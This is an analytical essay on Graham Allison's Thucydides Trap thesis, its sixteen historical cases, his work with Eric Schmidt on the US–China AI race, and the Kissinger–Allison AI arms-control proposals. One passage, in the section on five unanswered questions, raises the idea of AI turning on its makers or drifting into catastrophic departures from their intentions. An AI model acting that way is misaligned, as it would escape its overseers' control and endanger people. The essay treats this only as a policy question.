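# Graham Allison's Thucydides Trap and the US–China competition in artificial intelligence

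## The Thucydides Trap thesis and the disputes over its history

The Thucydides Trap is the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one, meaning the dominant state of its region or time. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard University and the first dean of its Kennedy School of Government, made the phrase famous with his book *Destined for War* (2017), which applies it to the United States and China. He had earlier served as an assistant secretary of defense in the Clinton administration, where he worked to remove nuclear weapons from former Soviet states, according to The Wire China's *Graham Allison on the Grandest Collision of All Time* (2022). From 2019 he extended the argument to artificial intelligence, which he treats as one part of the same rivalry.

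The idea comes from the *History of the Peloponnesian War* by Thucydides, an Athenian who lived through that war in the fifth century BCE. He wrote that "the rise of Athens and the fear that this instilled in Sparta" made the war inevitable. Allison writes that he coined the term, but the American novelist Herman Wouk had used nearly the same words in a lecture at the U.S. Naval War College in April 1980. Wouk compared the Cold War with the standoff between Athens and Sparta after their joint victory over Persia, and asked how a world threatened by nuclear weapons could break out of "this Thucydidean trap". He worried that nuclear-armed states still behaved like Greek cities. Allison turned the phrase into a claim about frequency, which historians can check. He argues that when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one, the strain "makes a violent clash the rule, not the exception".

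### How rivalry turns into war

Allison describes a series of steps toward war, none of which requires a government to want it. First, power shifts. The rising state sees that it has grown and concludes that its interests deserve more weight and that rules made before it was strong are holding it back. The ruling state sees the same rules as the order that allowed the newcomer to grow, and tries to reinforce them. It also becomes afraid. In a 2017 Carnegie Council interview, *Graham Allison on "Destined for War"*, Allison explained that a frightened ruling power draws closer to allies who might help its side of the balance, and so becomes entangled with them.

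By then a minor event can do great damage. Allison's standard example is 1914. Britain, worried by Germany's growth, had tied itself to France and Russia, while Germany had tied itself to Austria-Hungary, which it knew was weak. After a Serbian assassin killed the Austrian archduke in Sarajevo, each government reacted to the others until they were all at war. Allison sees possible equivalents today in North Korea and Taiwan. One side feels obliged to respond to a third party's provocation, the other feels obliged to respond in turn, and the reactions cascade, "often dragging people where they do not want to go", as he put it at the Carnegie Council's *Destined for War* event (2017). Domestic politics makes the cascade harder to stop. In *The U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, a later chapter for the Aspen Strategy Group, Allison observes that politicians try never to let a serious competitor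 look tougher than they do on national security.

Allison reads Thucydides' claim that war was "inevitable" as an exaggeration that means "likely", and he complains that the most common misreading of his book is that it predicts a war with China. He partly blames his publishers, who insisted on moving the question mark to the end of the subtitle. He does call confrontation and competition inevitable, and he expects war if both governments carry on with business as usual.

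### The sixteen cases

The evidence for "likely" is a list of sixteen rivalries since the late fifteenth century. A team at Harvard's Belfer Center, which Allison directed until 2017, compiled the list, and he presented it in a 2015 essay. According to the center's *Resources and Methodology*, the team began with broad histories and political science surveys, listed every contest they described between a major rising power and a major ruling one, and used the *New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements. A rivalry qualifies if the balance of power shifted rapidly between a ruling state and a rival that could displace it, either in a region or in a domain such as sea power. It counts as a war if the fighting killed at least 1,000 people a year, a threshold taken from the Correlates of War Project, a standard dataset of armed conflicts.

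Twelve rivalries crossed the threshold, from the wars between France and the Habsburgs in the sixteenth century to the war between the United States and Japan in 1941–45. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists four that did not:

- Portugal and Spain divided the newly explored lands by treaty in 1494, under the threat of excommunication by the pope and at a time when neither could easily afford a war.
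- Britain gave way to the United States in the Western Hemisphere in the early twentieth century. It faced nearer dangers, and it had no ally in the Americas to enlist.
- The United States and the Soviet Union fought through proxies in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan but kept their own armed forces out of open battle with each other.
- Germany, reunified in 1990, became the strongest political voice in Europe, ahead of Britain and France, and chose not to build armed forces to match its economy.

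The Belfer Center also lists fourteen other rivalries, many of them regional, that it is considering for a second phase. Seven of the fourteen ended in war. Sorting both lists by date gives the following shares.

| Rivalries | Number | Ended in war | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case file, all | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| Case file, before 1945 | 14 | 12 | 86% |
| Case file, after 1945 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Case file plus candidates, all | 30 | 19 | 63% |
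| Case file plus candidates, before 1945 | 23 | 18 | 78% |
| Case file plus candidates, after 1945 | 7 | 1 | 14% |

Allison's figure of 75 percent therefore averages two very different periods. It also describes only a small share of wars. The Belfer Center found that six of the 95 interstate wars since 1816 in the Correlates of War data meet its criteria.

### Disputes over the cases

Many of Allison's critics think his team chose and labeled the cases too loosely. The political scientist Steve Chan wrote a book against the thesis, questioning both the cases and Allison's reading of Thucydides. The book also criticizes power transition theory, the older academic account of war between rising and dominant states, to which Allison arguably owes a good deal. Arthur Waldron, a historian of China, opened his review, *There is no Thucydides Trap* (2017), by asserting that the classicists Donald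 Kagan and Ernst Badian had long ago proved that the Greek text contains no such trap. This objection matters less than it may seem to, because Athens and Sparta are not among the sixteen cases.

Waldron's point about the Russo-Japanese War is more damaging. Russia was the established power in 1904 and Japan the rising one, yet Japan attacked first, as it did again at Pearl Harbor. If the ruling power's fear drives these wars, we would expect the ruling power to attack first. Allison's team offers an answer by describing how Russian intervention and later the American oil embargo pushed Japan toward war. But a theory that fits whichever side attacks first is hard to test, especially when, as the Belfer Center insists, it makes no claim about whether war is most likely during the rise, at parity or afterwards. Foreign policy scholars Hal Brands and Michael Beckley instead attribute some of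 the same wars to rising powers that lashed out when their growth stalled and they feared decline.

Allison says his case file can't suffer from selection bias because it contains every case his team could find, not a sample. That holds only if other researchers would find the same cases. *Harvard v NYU* describes a replication at New York University that found 21 cases, then set three aside as dynastic or religious struggles. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Is US War With China Inevitable?* calls the measurement of power vague and arbitrary, and the Belfer Center concedes that no agreed measure exists.

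Some of the oddities in the case list barely affect the result. Counting the Second World War as one case instead of two gives 11 wars in 15 cases, and splitting Japan's wars against China and Russia into two cases gives 13 in 17, so the share stays near 75 percent. Adding the fourteen candidate cases lowers it to 63 percent. The claim that war follows "more often than not" holds in all of these recounts, at least for the centuries before 1945, but the exact share varies. The Belfer Center replies "Agreed" to the complaint that sixteen cases are too few for any law, and adds that it never meant the file for statisticians. That position is reasonable, though it fits awkwardly with a thesis that most people first encounter as a statistic, "twelve out of sixteen".

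James Holmes, who teaches strategy at the U.S. Naval War College, objects that the thesis leaves too little room for leaders' choices. In *Enough About the 'Thucydides Trap' Already* (2026), he grants that Allison has found a real force in international affairs but argues that it is only one of many. He recalls chairing a panel in 2018 and asking Allison whether the trap was a sand trap, which a golfer can play out of, or a steel trap, and says Allison answered that it was steel.

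The remark is hard to reconcile with what Allison has said in print. In 2017 he told the Carnegie Council that neither Xi Jinping nor Donald Trump could blame "some iron law of history" for a war, because a war would result from mistakes they could have avoided. The later Aspen chapter repeats the point and draws lessons from the peaceful cases. British leaders learned to separate their vital interests from merely vested ones, and the Cold War rivals set up a hotline and signed arms control agreements. Holmes's complaint about the title is fair, but his complaint about the argument is weaker.

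If skilled diplomacy explains the four peaceful outcomes and poor diplomacy the twelve wars, Allison's answer still leaves open how much of the danger came from the shift in power itself. His cases alone cannot settle this, because every one of them involves such a shift. Measuring the effect would also require counting how many great-power rivalries ended in war when the balance of power held steady.

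### Nuclear weapons

Gao Zhikai, a professor at Soochow University in China and vice president of the think tank Center for China and Globalization, believes that nuclear weapons make the comparison invalid. In *Given These Two Preconditions, China and the US Will Reach "Inevitable Peace"* (2026), published in Chinese, he points out that all the wars in Allison's book were conventional. He argues that conclusions drawn from them may have some force for states without nuclear weapons, but not for two nuclear-armed states. He also considers the thesis dangerous, because Americans who believe war must come and see China growing stronger every year may decide it is better to fight soon.

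Gao's argument rests on mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power can attack the other without being destroyed in return. MAD requires each side to be able to survive a first strike with enough weapons to retaliate, so that striking first gains nothing. Allison accepts this, and told the Carnegie Council that MAD turns two enemies into Siamese twins, each of whom may want to strangle the other but would be committing suicide. According to Gao, Allison said at Davos in 2026 that the United States and China could coexist, but maintained that Thucydides' logic still held.

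The cases after 1945 support Gao, but there are only two. If the four peaceful outcomes had fallen at random among the sixteen rivalries, there would have been a 1 in 20 chance that both postwar ones were peaceful. Germany's rise is also weak evidence about deterrence between rivals, because Germany has no nuclear weapons and the Belfer Center attributes its peaceful rise to economic integration and military restraint, against a background of American protection. In the other case, the Cold War, most historians credit the fear of nuclear destruction for the outcome, though some stress the distance between the two countries or the reconnaissance that reduced misunderstandings.

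The candidate list includes one more pair of nuclear rivals, the Soviet Union and China. They fought on their border in 1969, but the Belfer Center codes the rivalry as "no war". The only postwar candidate that ended in war was the rivalry between Iran and Iraq, neither of which had nuclear weapons.

The record therefore includes two rivalries between nuclear powers, and neither led to war. That is enough to rule out reading 75 percent, or 86, as the odds of a war between the United States and China, but it does not establish an "inevitable peace". Gao himself makes that peace conditional on China being strong, its army being unbeatable, and Americans recognizing both. In Allison's account, moreover, wars start more through accidents and escalation than through deliberate attack, and deterrence offers less protection against wars that start that way. The United States and the Soviet Union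 came close to war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, although both had nuclear weapons. American nuclear weapons also failed to prevent a war with China in Korea from 1950, when China had none.

### Xi Jinping's use of the phrase

Xi's use of the phrase has changed. In Seattle in 2015 he said there was no such thing as the Thucydides Trap, and in 2023 he told the American senator Chuck Schumer that it was not inevitable, according to the Harvard Kennedy School. In 2026 he was seeking something each of the three times he raised it with Donald Trump.

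In Beijing on May 14, Xi asked whether the two countries could overcome the trap and create "a new paradigm of major-country relations". According to the official Chinese account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he meant a relationship of "constructive strategic stability", with cooperation as the mainstay and competition within proper limits. He also asked the United States to use "extra caution" over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, and warned that mishandling it could lead to clashes and even conflicts. Taiwan is one of the triggers that Allison worries about, and Xi's request made restraint the United States' responsibility.

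The two governments meant different things by strategic stability. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. Beijing presented strategic stability as a doctrine. The White House adopted the phrase too, but tied it to "fairness and reciprocity" and presented the summit as a package of practical deals.

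Xi was more emphatic at the White House in September, saying, "The Thucydides Trap can be overcome." He added that China's national rejuvenation and making America great again could go hand in hand. Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, interprets this as a proposal that neither country treat the other's successes as an existential threat. Wang also notes that the visit brought no breakthrough on trade or AI.

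The third occasion was a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, which Vladimir Putin also attended. Zhao and Sun (2026) report in *China, Russia, US hold groundbreaking summit in South China's Shenzhen* that Xi called on the three countries to avoid the trap. He asked them to respect one another's core interests and red lines, and to communicate in advance on sensitive matters. For Beijing, the term "core interests" covers Taiwan above all. The three leaders also declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

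A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the phrase serves Xi well because it casts China as the country trying to rise above conflict and the United States as the one likely to fall into the trap. Allison blames both, the ruling power for its fear and the rising power for its arrogance, and expects "painful adaptations" from each. Beijing would nonetheless welcome some of the concessions he has suggested. He told the Carnegie Council in 2017 that the United States had no vital interest in who owns which island in the South China Sea, and that he could imagine limits on US military exercises with South Korea if North Korea accepted limits on its missile tests.

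## The case that the United States must win the AI race

Allison's first worry about artificial intelligence was that the United States might lose to China. Between 2019 and 2021 he put his name to four texts warning that China was catching up or already ahead. Two of them call AI a race that the United States "can and must win".

### The texts and the project behind them

The first was *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, an essay published in The National Interest in late 2019. Allison signed it alone but wrote most of it as "we", explaining that he had spent a year working with "a prominent leader in the technology industry" who wished to remain anonymous. In August 2020 he published almost the same text through the Belfer Center as *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* and named Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as co-author.

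Both versions end with advice for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had recently set up to work out how the United States could keep its lead. Schmidt chaired the commission, so in 2020 he was signing recommendations to a body he ran. The 2019 essay also mentions that he was the chair, but its readers could not know that he had probably helped write the advice.

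Allison and Schmidt published a short commentary, *Is China Winning the AI Race?*, in Project Syndicate the same month, and The ASEAN Post also carried it. They treated the pandemic as an early test of which country could use AI in an emergency. China had locked down the 60 million people of Hubei province, tracked their movements with algorithms and issued apps that showed whether a person had to quarantine. They wrote that the Trump administration had used AI mainly as a buzzword. Their longer paper of the same month expected the United States to stay narrowly ahead for five years, but in the commentary they concluded that China was "already surpassing US capabilities where it matters most". The pandemic is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a lockdown on that scale would slow a virus with or without AI, and the commentary does not separate the effect of AI from that of the lockdown.

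*The Great Tech Rivalry* (Allison, Klyman and colleagues, 2021) compared the United States and China in AI and five other technologies, including semiconductors and 5G mobile networks. The report came out of a larger study, directed by Allison, that began as memos for the incoming administration after the November 2020 election. According to the Belfer Center's *The Great Rivalry*, his team gave the memos to the people leading strategic reviews for both Biden and Trump. A companion volume, *The Great Military Rivalry* (Allison and Glick-Unterman, 2021), covers the armed forces.

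Both volumes appeared under the Avoiding Great Power War Project, which Allison directs at the Belfer Center. Its premise is that past great-power conflicts can help explain relations among the United States, Russia and China today. The Belfer Center's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) lists the project's products, including a weekly scorecard of the war in Ukraine and an article on AI arms control that Allison wrote with former secretary of state Henry Kissinger. Allison has also written two teaching cases for the project, one on the challenge from China and one on a quarantine of Taiwan. Staff at the National Security Council and the Departments of Defense and State now use them too, according to the Belfer Center's *2025 Center-Wide Activities*.

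### Where the Thucydides Trap comes in

The trap plays a small part in the AI argument. The Belfer Center paper uses the phrase "Thucydidean rivalry between a meteorically rising China and a colossal ruling United States" to introduce the risks of an AI arms race. Allison and Schmidt do not draw on the sixteen historical cases, and none of their claims about AI depends on them. Their account of who leads in speech recognition, for example, could be right even if the thesis about rising powers were wrong.

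Many American officials called China a "near-peer competitor", meaning a rival that is still catching up. Allison and Schmidt insist that in AI it is already a "full-spectrum peer competitor", roughly equal in both commercial and military uses. The label matters so much to them because the trap applies to AI only if China is that close. Showing that it is requires evidence about the technology, which the historical cases cannot provide.

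The paper's purpose is also in tension with Allison's thesis. He argues that the ruling power's fear is a major cause of war, yet he and Schmidt write "to sound an alarm", and their first recommendation is that Americans wake up. They answer that rivals can compete and cooperate at once, as Samsung does when it supplies parts for Apple's iPhone, but neither company has to worry that the other will attack it.

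### Six groups of indicators

To show that China had caught up, Allison and Schmidt collected figures under six headings. The 2021 report updated some of them.

| Indicator | August 2020 paper | December 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Chinese mobile payments 50 times American ones; 700 million users of the speech company iFlytek, against 375 million for Apple's Siri | Mobile payments 150 times American ones; same figure for iFlytek |
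| Financial markets | Nine of the 20 most valuable internet companies Chinese; five of the top ten AI startups | Seven of 20; three of ten |
| Papers and patents | 2.5 times as many Chinese AI patent filings in 2018; China to lead in the top 1 percent of papers by 2025 | China ahead in total AI citations; same forecast for 2025 |
| Competitions | 84 Chinese gold medals at the informatics olympiad for school students, against 52 American | 88 against 55 |
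| Talent | 185,000 Chinese computer science graduates a year, against 65,000 American | China on track for twice as many science and engineering doctorates by 2025 |
| National environment | Chinese willing to share personal data outnumber the unwilling five to one; Americans evenly split | Not among the listed indicators |

The argument depended on data. Machine learning systems improve with more examples, and the authors thought China would have more than any other country because it had 1.4 billion people and fewer privacy rules. They called China the Saudi Arabia of the century's most valuable commodity. Lenders there learned more about a customer's habits from every mobile payment, for instance, and the government had given four facial recognition companies access to a database of more than 1.4 billion citizens' photographs.

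America's advantage was that it could recruit from everywhere. Allison and Schmidt thought that the most gifted 0.0001 percent of people make the difference in advanced research. If talent is evenly spread, that is about 7,700 of the world's 7.7 billion people, but only 1,400 of them are in China. China could not easily recruit the rest, since it had naturalized only about a thousand foreign-born people in a year. Their forecast therefore depended on what kind of progress came next. China's data would give it the advantage if the 2020s were spent applying known methods, but America's researchers would put the United States ahead if the decade brought new breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI.

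Other analysts at the time read the evidence differently. ITIF's *‘Decoupling’ the U.S. From China Would Backfire* (2020) cites an August 2019 study by the Center for Data Innovation, which ranked the United States first in talent, research, development and hardware, and China first only in adoption and access to data. The study's findings on data and talent are close to Allison and Schmidt's, but it treated hardware as a separate category and they did not. They mentioned hardware mainly by counting supercomputers, of which China had 219 of the world's fastest 500 and the United States 116.

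Frey (2020), in *China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance*, recalled that American computer scientists met in 1988 to assess Japan's new machines and concluded that the United States was no longer far ahead. Japan never became the world's technological leader. *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, was less certain, suggesting that China's billions in state funding might pay off despite some waste or might distort the market.

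### Why losing would matter

Allison and Schmidt gave a political reason and a military one for wanting the United States to win. The political reason was that AI could help the Chinese Communist Party stay in power by making a complex society easier to manage. Since the Soviet collapse, many Americans had assumed that authoritarian governments would eventually fail because they could not manage such a society. Allison and Schmidt compared Xi Jinping's task of keeping 90 million party members loyal with Amazon's of keeping 100 million Prime subscribers, and pointed out that Amazon uses algorithms both to please subscribers and to catch those who break the rules. Schmidt had argued elsewhere that the Soviet Union might have won the Cold War with such tools.

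This is a better explanation of why China wants AI than of why the United States must win. According to the paper, Americans have "rightly chosen not to compete" in using AI to govern. An American lead in other uses would not stop the Party from watching its own citizens. A stronger argument is that such a lead might make the Chinese model less attractive to other governments, but the paper offers little evidence about what those governments would choose.

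The military argument begins with AI's speed. Fighter pilots repeatedly observe, orient themselves, decide and act, and the pilot who completes this cycle faster usually wins. AI can complete it many times faster than a person. In 2019 Allison wrote that sending a pilot into battle without an AI co-pilot would become irresponsible. By 2020 he and Schmidt were instead using the example of a human pilot facing an aircraft flown by AI.

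They also argued that the leader in AI would be the first to learn which existing weapons AI had made obsolete. They gave the example of the submarine. In 1914, after Britain had spent heavily on a surface fleet, a single German U-boat sank three British armored cruisers in one morning. Swarms of cheap drones might do the same to aircraft carriers, or AI might learn to detect stealth aircraft. The example shows how much damage such a surprise can do, but it is weaker evidence for the value of being first, because Germany lost the war and Britain's surface fleet kept up the blockade that helped defeat it. Whether a lead in AI would be more decisive is disputed.

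### Five pointers toward winning

The Belfer Center paper ends with five pointers for American strategy:

1. Americans should recognize that they face a serious competitor. People run faster in a marathon than they do alone.
2. The United States cannot be the biggest, so it should try to be the smartest, by recruiting from the whole world.
3. It should make use of English, the common language of science, business and the web.
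4. American companies should build on their early lead in platforms such as Android and Instagram. (The authors' example in chip design, Arm, is in fact British.)
5. The two countries should cooperate where neither can protect its vital interests alone, as with climate change or a crisis over Taiwan. The authors suspected that limits on AI might belong on this list.

None of the five is about China's access to advanced chips or how much computing power American developers would need. Allison and Schmidt expected the United States to keep its lead in advanced semiconductors for another decade. But they wrote that in AI "brain power matters more than computing power", and they did not treat the chip lead as a reason China might fail to overtake the United States.

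### What the 2021 report added

Allison and colleagues reached the same verdict in 2021, although their own figures showed that China's share of the most valuable internet companies and AI startups had fallen (see table). They still introduced these figures with the sentence "Financial markets reflect these realities", and still used venture capital figures from 2018. They added that China had overtaken the United States in total citations of AI papers, but that Americans remained far ahead in best-paper awards at major conferences. They took these awards as a sign of breakthroughs.

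Their new evidence on talent also favored the United States. The 2020 paper had reported that four of every five Chinese students abroad now went home. But the 2021 report found that more than 90 percent of those who earned AI doctorates in the United States, the group that matters most for AI research, stayed for at least five years.

The report's central judgment came from a few connected people. It calls China a full-spectrum peer competitor "in the words of Eric Schmidt" and cites his paper with Allison, who had already used the phrase in 2019. Schmidt was also one of the report's outside reviewers. For its forecast, the report quotes his commission, which thought China could surpass the United States within a decade if trends did not change. Because these opinions are not independent, they shouldn't count as several.

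In 2020 Allison and Schmidt wrote that the United States would have the advantage if progress came from leaps like deep learning. In a small revision that turned out to matter, the 2021 version refers to leaps "in algorithms and hardware".

### How the forecasts turned out

Allison and Schmidt expected the United States to "maintain a narrow lead over the next five years", after which China would catch up and quickly pass it. The same sentence appears in the 2019 essay, so the five years ended in late 2024 or August 2025, depending on which publication they are counted from.

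By October 2026, China had not overtaken the United States, at least in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. That month Allison moderated a Harvard forum with Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), Sullivan put the American lead at "somewhere in the order of six months or so". Ylli Bajraktari, the former executive director of Schmidt's commission, agreed that the United States was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck".

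Alvin Graylin had given a smaller estimate around the spring of 2026. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, published by the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, he wrote that the gap had shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. Both estimates could be right if the gap widened over the summer, but neither man explained how he measured it, so the difference between them is weak evidence of a trend. Each estimate also fits its author's policy views. Sullivan served in an administration that restricted chip exports to China, and he credits the lead largely to chips. Graylin thinks that the restrictions have gone too far and that China has kept up despite them.

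The first half of the forecast was therefore right, since the lead was narrow and lasted at least five years. The second half has so far been wrong for frontier models. Allison and Schmidt might reply that they were describing "the current trajectory", which the United States then changed by restricting China's access to chips. That is a fair defense of the forecast but a weaker defense of their analysis, because they did not recommend chip restrictions.

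#### Chips and brainpower

The claim that brainpower matters more than computing power has held up less well. Sullivan told the Harvard forum that China makes only about 4 percent as many chips as the American company Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 percent. If both figures use the same base, about nine-tenths of the computing power available to Chinese developers comes from chips China did not make. American companies are also investing heavily in computing power. Graylin puts their planned spending on AI infrastructure at more than $800 billion a year from 2025 to 2027, and says China's construction is a fraction of that size.

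Skilled people still matter a great deal. Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of American ones with much less hardware, and Graylin says the shortage pushed the Chinese company DeepSeek toward more efficient methods. By his count, about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China. Talent has probably kept China close, while chips have helped keep the United States ahead. This is hard to test cleanly because no two countries have equal hardware and unequal talent.

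The forecast about chips themselves was more accurate. Graylin, who has good reason to play down the American lead, places Chinese chips one to two generations behind the best Western ones. Allison and colleagues warned in 2021 that China "may soon catch up" in making and designing chips, but five years later it still has not.

#### Papers and adoption

The forecasts about research are harder to check. Graylin says researchers in China now publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers, which fits the general direction that Allison and Schmidt expected. But that figure counts all papers, so it cannot be used to test their most specific forecast, that the United States would fall to second place in the most-cited 1 percent of papers by 2025.

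Their forecast looks stronger if it was about adoption, as it arguably was. They wrote of China overtaking the United States "in applying AI", which a country can do without building the best model. Graylin reports that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese in April 2026. Developers had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times, and China accounted for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots.

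These figures show that Chinese AI is popular and cheap, but not that China uses AI more or better than the United States does. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and most AI use doesn't go through it. Download counts favor open models, whose files anyone can copy, over the closed models that leading American companies sell as a service. Many industrial robots do repetitive work that needs little AI. A fair test would compare how much of each country's economy uses AI and how much the country gains from using it.

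A country's lead in building AI models can be shorter than the time its armed forces take to adopt them. Graylin notes that American military approval of a new model can take more than 12 months. Sullivan's six-month lead would be gone before soldiers could use it, unless Chinese forces are just as slow.

#### Which indicators were informative

Mobile payments were the least useful indicator. The ratio tripled between the 2020 paper and the 2021 report but did not predict who would build the best general-purpose models. Those models learn mainly from text and computer code, so purchase records and millions of photographs of faces were little help. China's data gave it a real advantage in lending and surveillance, but not in language models. English, which Allison and Schmidt valued for business and science, may have mattered more as a source of training text.

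Patent counts and school medals were not much better indicators, and the authors had warned that not all patents are equal. The supply of trained researchers was informative because it helps explain how China stayed so close. The American lead in advanced semiconductors, which they mentioned in passing, was also informative.

They also relied on a misleading list of Chinese companies. They reported that Xi had chosen Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime as national champions. Of these, only Alibaba features prominently in Graylin's account of the leading models, alongside DeepSeek, ByteDance and younger firms such as MiniMax and Moonshot. He describes them as commercial rivals fighting to survive, and says that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before the company became famous in January 2025.

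## The case for agreeing limits on AI with China

Allison and Schmidt worried about the race itself as well as about losing it. In their 2020 paper, they argued that Americans could and must win, but they also listed five "unanswered questions" about a race without limits. Both men have since continued to work on those questions, Allison with Henry Kissinger and Schmidt with several other co-authors.

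### Five unanswered questions

In their Belfer Center paper, Allison and Schmidt asked whether machines a thousand times smarter than humans could cause the kind of disaster familiar from films, in which a computer network turns on its makers. They were skeptical, but admitted that science fiction had been turning into fact faster than they expected. They also took up Kissinger's question of whether AI left to itself would develop "slight deviations" that could grow into "catastrophic departures". Even a system that wasn't hostile might drift from its makers' intentions, in steps too small to alarm anyone.

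The other three questions come from the Cold War. Allison and Schmidt asked whether the United States should try to share AI with China, as Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had suggested for the atomic bomb in 1945. They also asked whether an AI race would level off at a stalemate like mutual assured destruction, and whether the two countries had common interests they had not yet noticed. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union found a common interest in preventing a misunderstanding from leading to war.

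Whether limits are possible depends heavily on whether the AI competition can reach a stalemate. Once the United States and the Soviet Union had reached mutual assured destruction, extra warheads added little safety (although both kept building them for years), and negotiating became less risky. Allison and Schmidt wrote that in AI they had "not been able to identify any analogous plateau". If there is none, a lead continues to bring advantages, and neither country reaches a point where it can safely stop.

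### Stimson's proposal and its failure

*The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) recounts what became of Stimson's proposal that the United States share its atomic monopoly with the Soviet Union and Britain so that the three could prevent the bomb from spreading. A committee under Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, turned this into a plan for a United Nations authority that would own all atomic weapons. The United States would hand over its bombs and its secrets, and no country could build its own. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the UN in 1946, but the Soviet representative rejected it, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later.

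Stimson's memorandum to President Truman of September 11, 1945, proposed less than the word "share" suggests. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to do the same. Stimson wanted to approach Moscow directly because he thought the Soviets would not take a proposal from a large group of nations seriously. Baruch did roughly what Stimson had advised against, so the failure at the UN is weak evidence about whether Stimson's approach would have worked. His approach might well have failed too, since Stalin had already ordered a crash program to build a bomb.

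In 2020, Allison and Schmidt floated an AI version of Stimson's proposal that was bolder than the original. They suggested exploring whether the United States and China could jointly develop military applications of AI, but conceded that this might fail. It is hard to see how a country could do this and also win the race, and Allison's 2023 proposals do not include the idea.

### What Kissinger and Allison proposed

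Kissinger and Allison start by noting how much the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on while trying to defeat each other. They tacitly left each other's surveillance alone. They stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and in 1972 they limited missile defenses so that neither would feel pressure to strike first. Later treaties capped and then cut the number of missiles. They also worked to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Some of these limits came before mutual assured destruction, when both sides still hoped for superiority, which suggests that AI rivals need not wait for a stalemate before agreeing on limits.

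Many of the treaties have since lapsed. The United States left the missile defense treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a center at the University of Pennsylvania. The center doubts that anyone can rebuild the old treaty system now that there are three nuclear "peers". But it thinks governments may find it easier to agree on AI's role in nuclear weapons than on other questions about either technology.

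Kissinger and Allison saw three differences between AI and nuclear weapons, so they did not expect to copy nuclear arms control. Governments built the bomb, but private companies are building AI, and as they compete they will give too little weight to national interests. Inspectors can count missiles but not ideas, and they cannot easily observe how a country uses software. Nuclear arms control took decades, and AI is advancing too fast for negotiations that long. Kissinger and Allison wanted limits in place before machines began to set their own objectives, which some experts then expected within five years.

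AI is harder to count than nuclear weapons, but the difference is overstated. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips in large buildings, and Kissinger and Allison wanted regulators to track that computing capacity. It is harder to find out what the chips are doing, and nuclear negotiators had a similar difficulty. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Americans and Soviets differed over how many inspections a complete test ban should allow on Soviet soil. The Americans wanted seven a year, and the Soviets offered three. That summer they settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. An AI agreement might likewise cover the size of data centers and leave out the work done inside them, but then it would miss much of what people worry about.

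Kissinger and Allison proposed a US national commission to draft mandatory safeguards, including tests for extreme risks before a company releases a model. They also wanted President Biden and Xi Jinping to discuss AI privately as soon as possible. Only the United States and China could train the most advanced models at the time, which gave them a "narrow window" to agree before others caught up. A group of American and Chinese scientists would advise the two leaders, and an international agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency would follow in the longer run.

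They rejected three more drastic ideas: a six-month pause (which they attributed to Elon Musk), the abolition of AI, and control by a global body. They thought all three would require leading states to give up some sovereignty. They did not explain how the global body would differ from the agency they wanted. Perhaps they were thinking that the atomic agency inspects countries with their consent and cannot overrule them.

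### Whether great powers give up dangerous technologies

Allison and Kissinger argued against a pause on the grounds that no great power has ever forgone developing a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. But in November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Kissinger, then his national security adviser, oversaw the review behind the decision. The treaty banning such weapons came more than two years later.

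Kissinger and Allison could answer that the United States had already developed biological weapons before it gave them up. It also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and its officials doubted that germs were much use in war. They could therefore keep their claim by limiting it to technologies that a great power thinks it cannot do without. That narrower claim is plausible, but the dispute is about whether AI is one of those technologies.

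The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons program, which the treaty had no inspectors to find. A country that gave up AI on trust could be deceived in the same way, with worse results. This is a reason to require verification for any serious limit on AI, including those that Kissinger and Allison favored. It is no stronger an objection to the proposed pause, which would have applied to every laboratory and lasted only months.

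### Allison's later views

Kissinger died in November 2023, the month after the article appeared. In a 2024 memo for the Aspen Strategy Group, *The National Insecurity of AI*, Allison placed AI "at the forefront of the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen". He wrote that the United States and China were competing for supremacy in AI, "whatever that means", and that almost all American national security experts thought their country must stay ahead.

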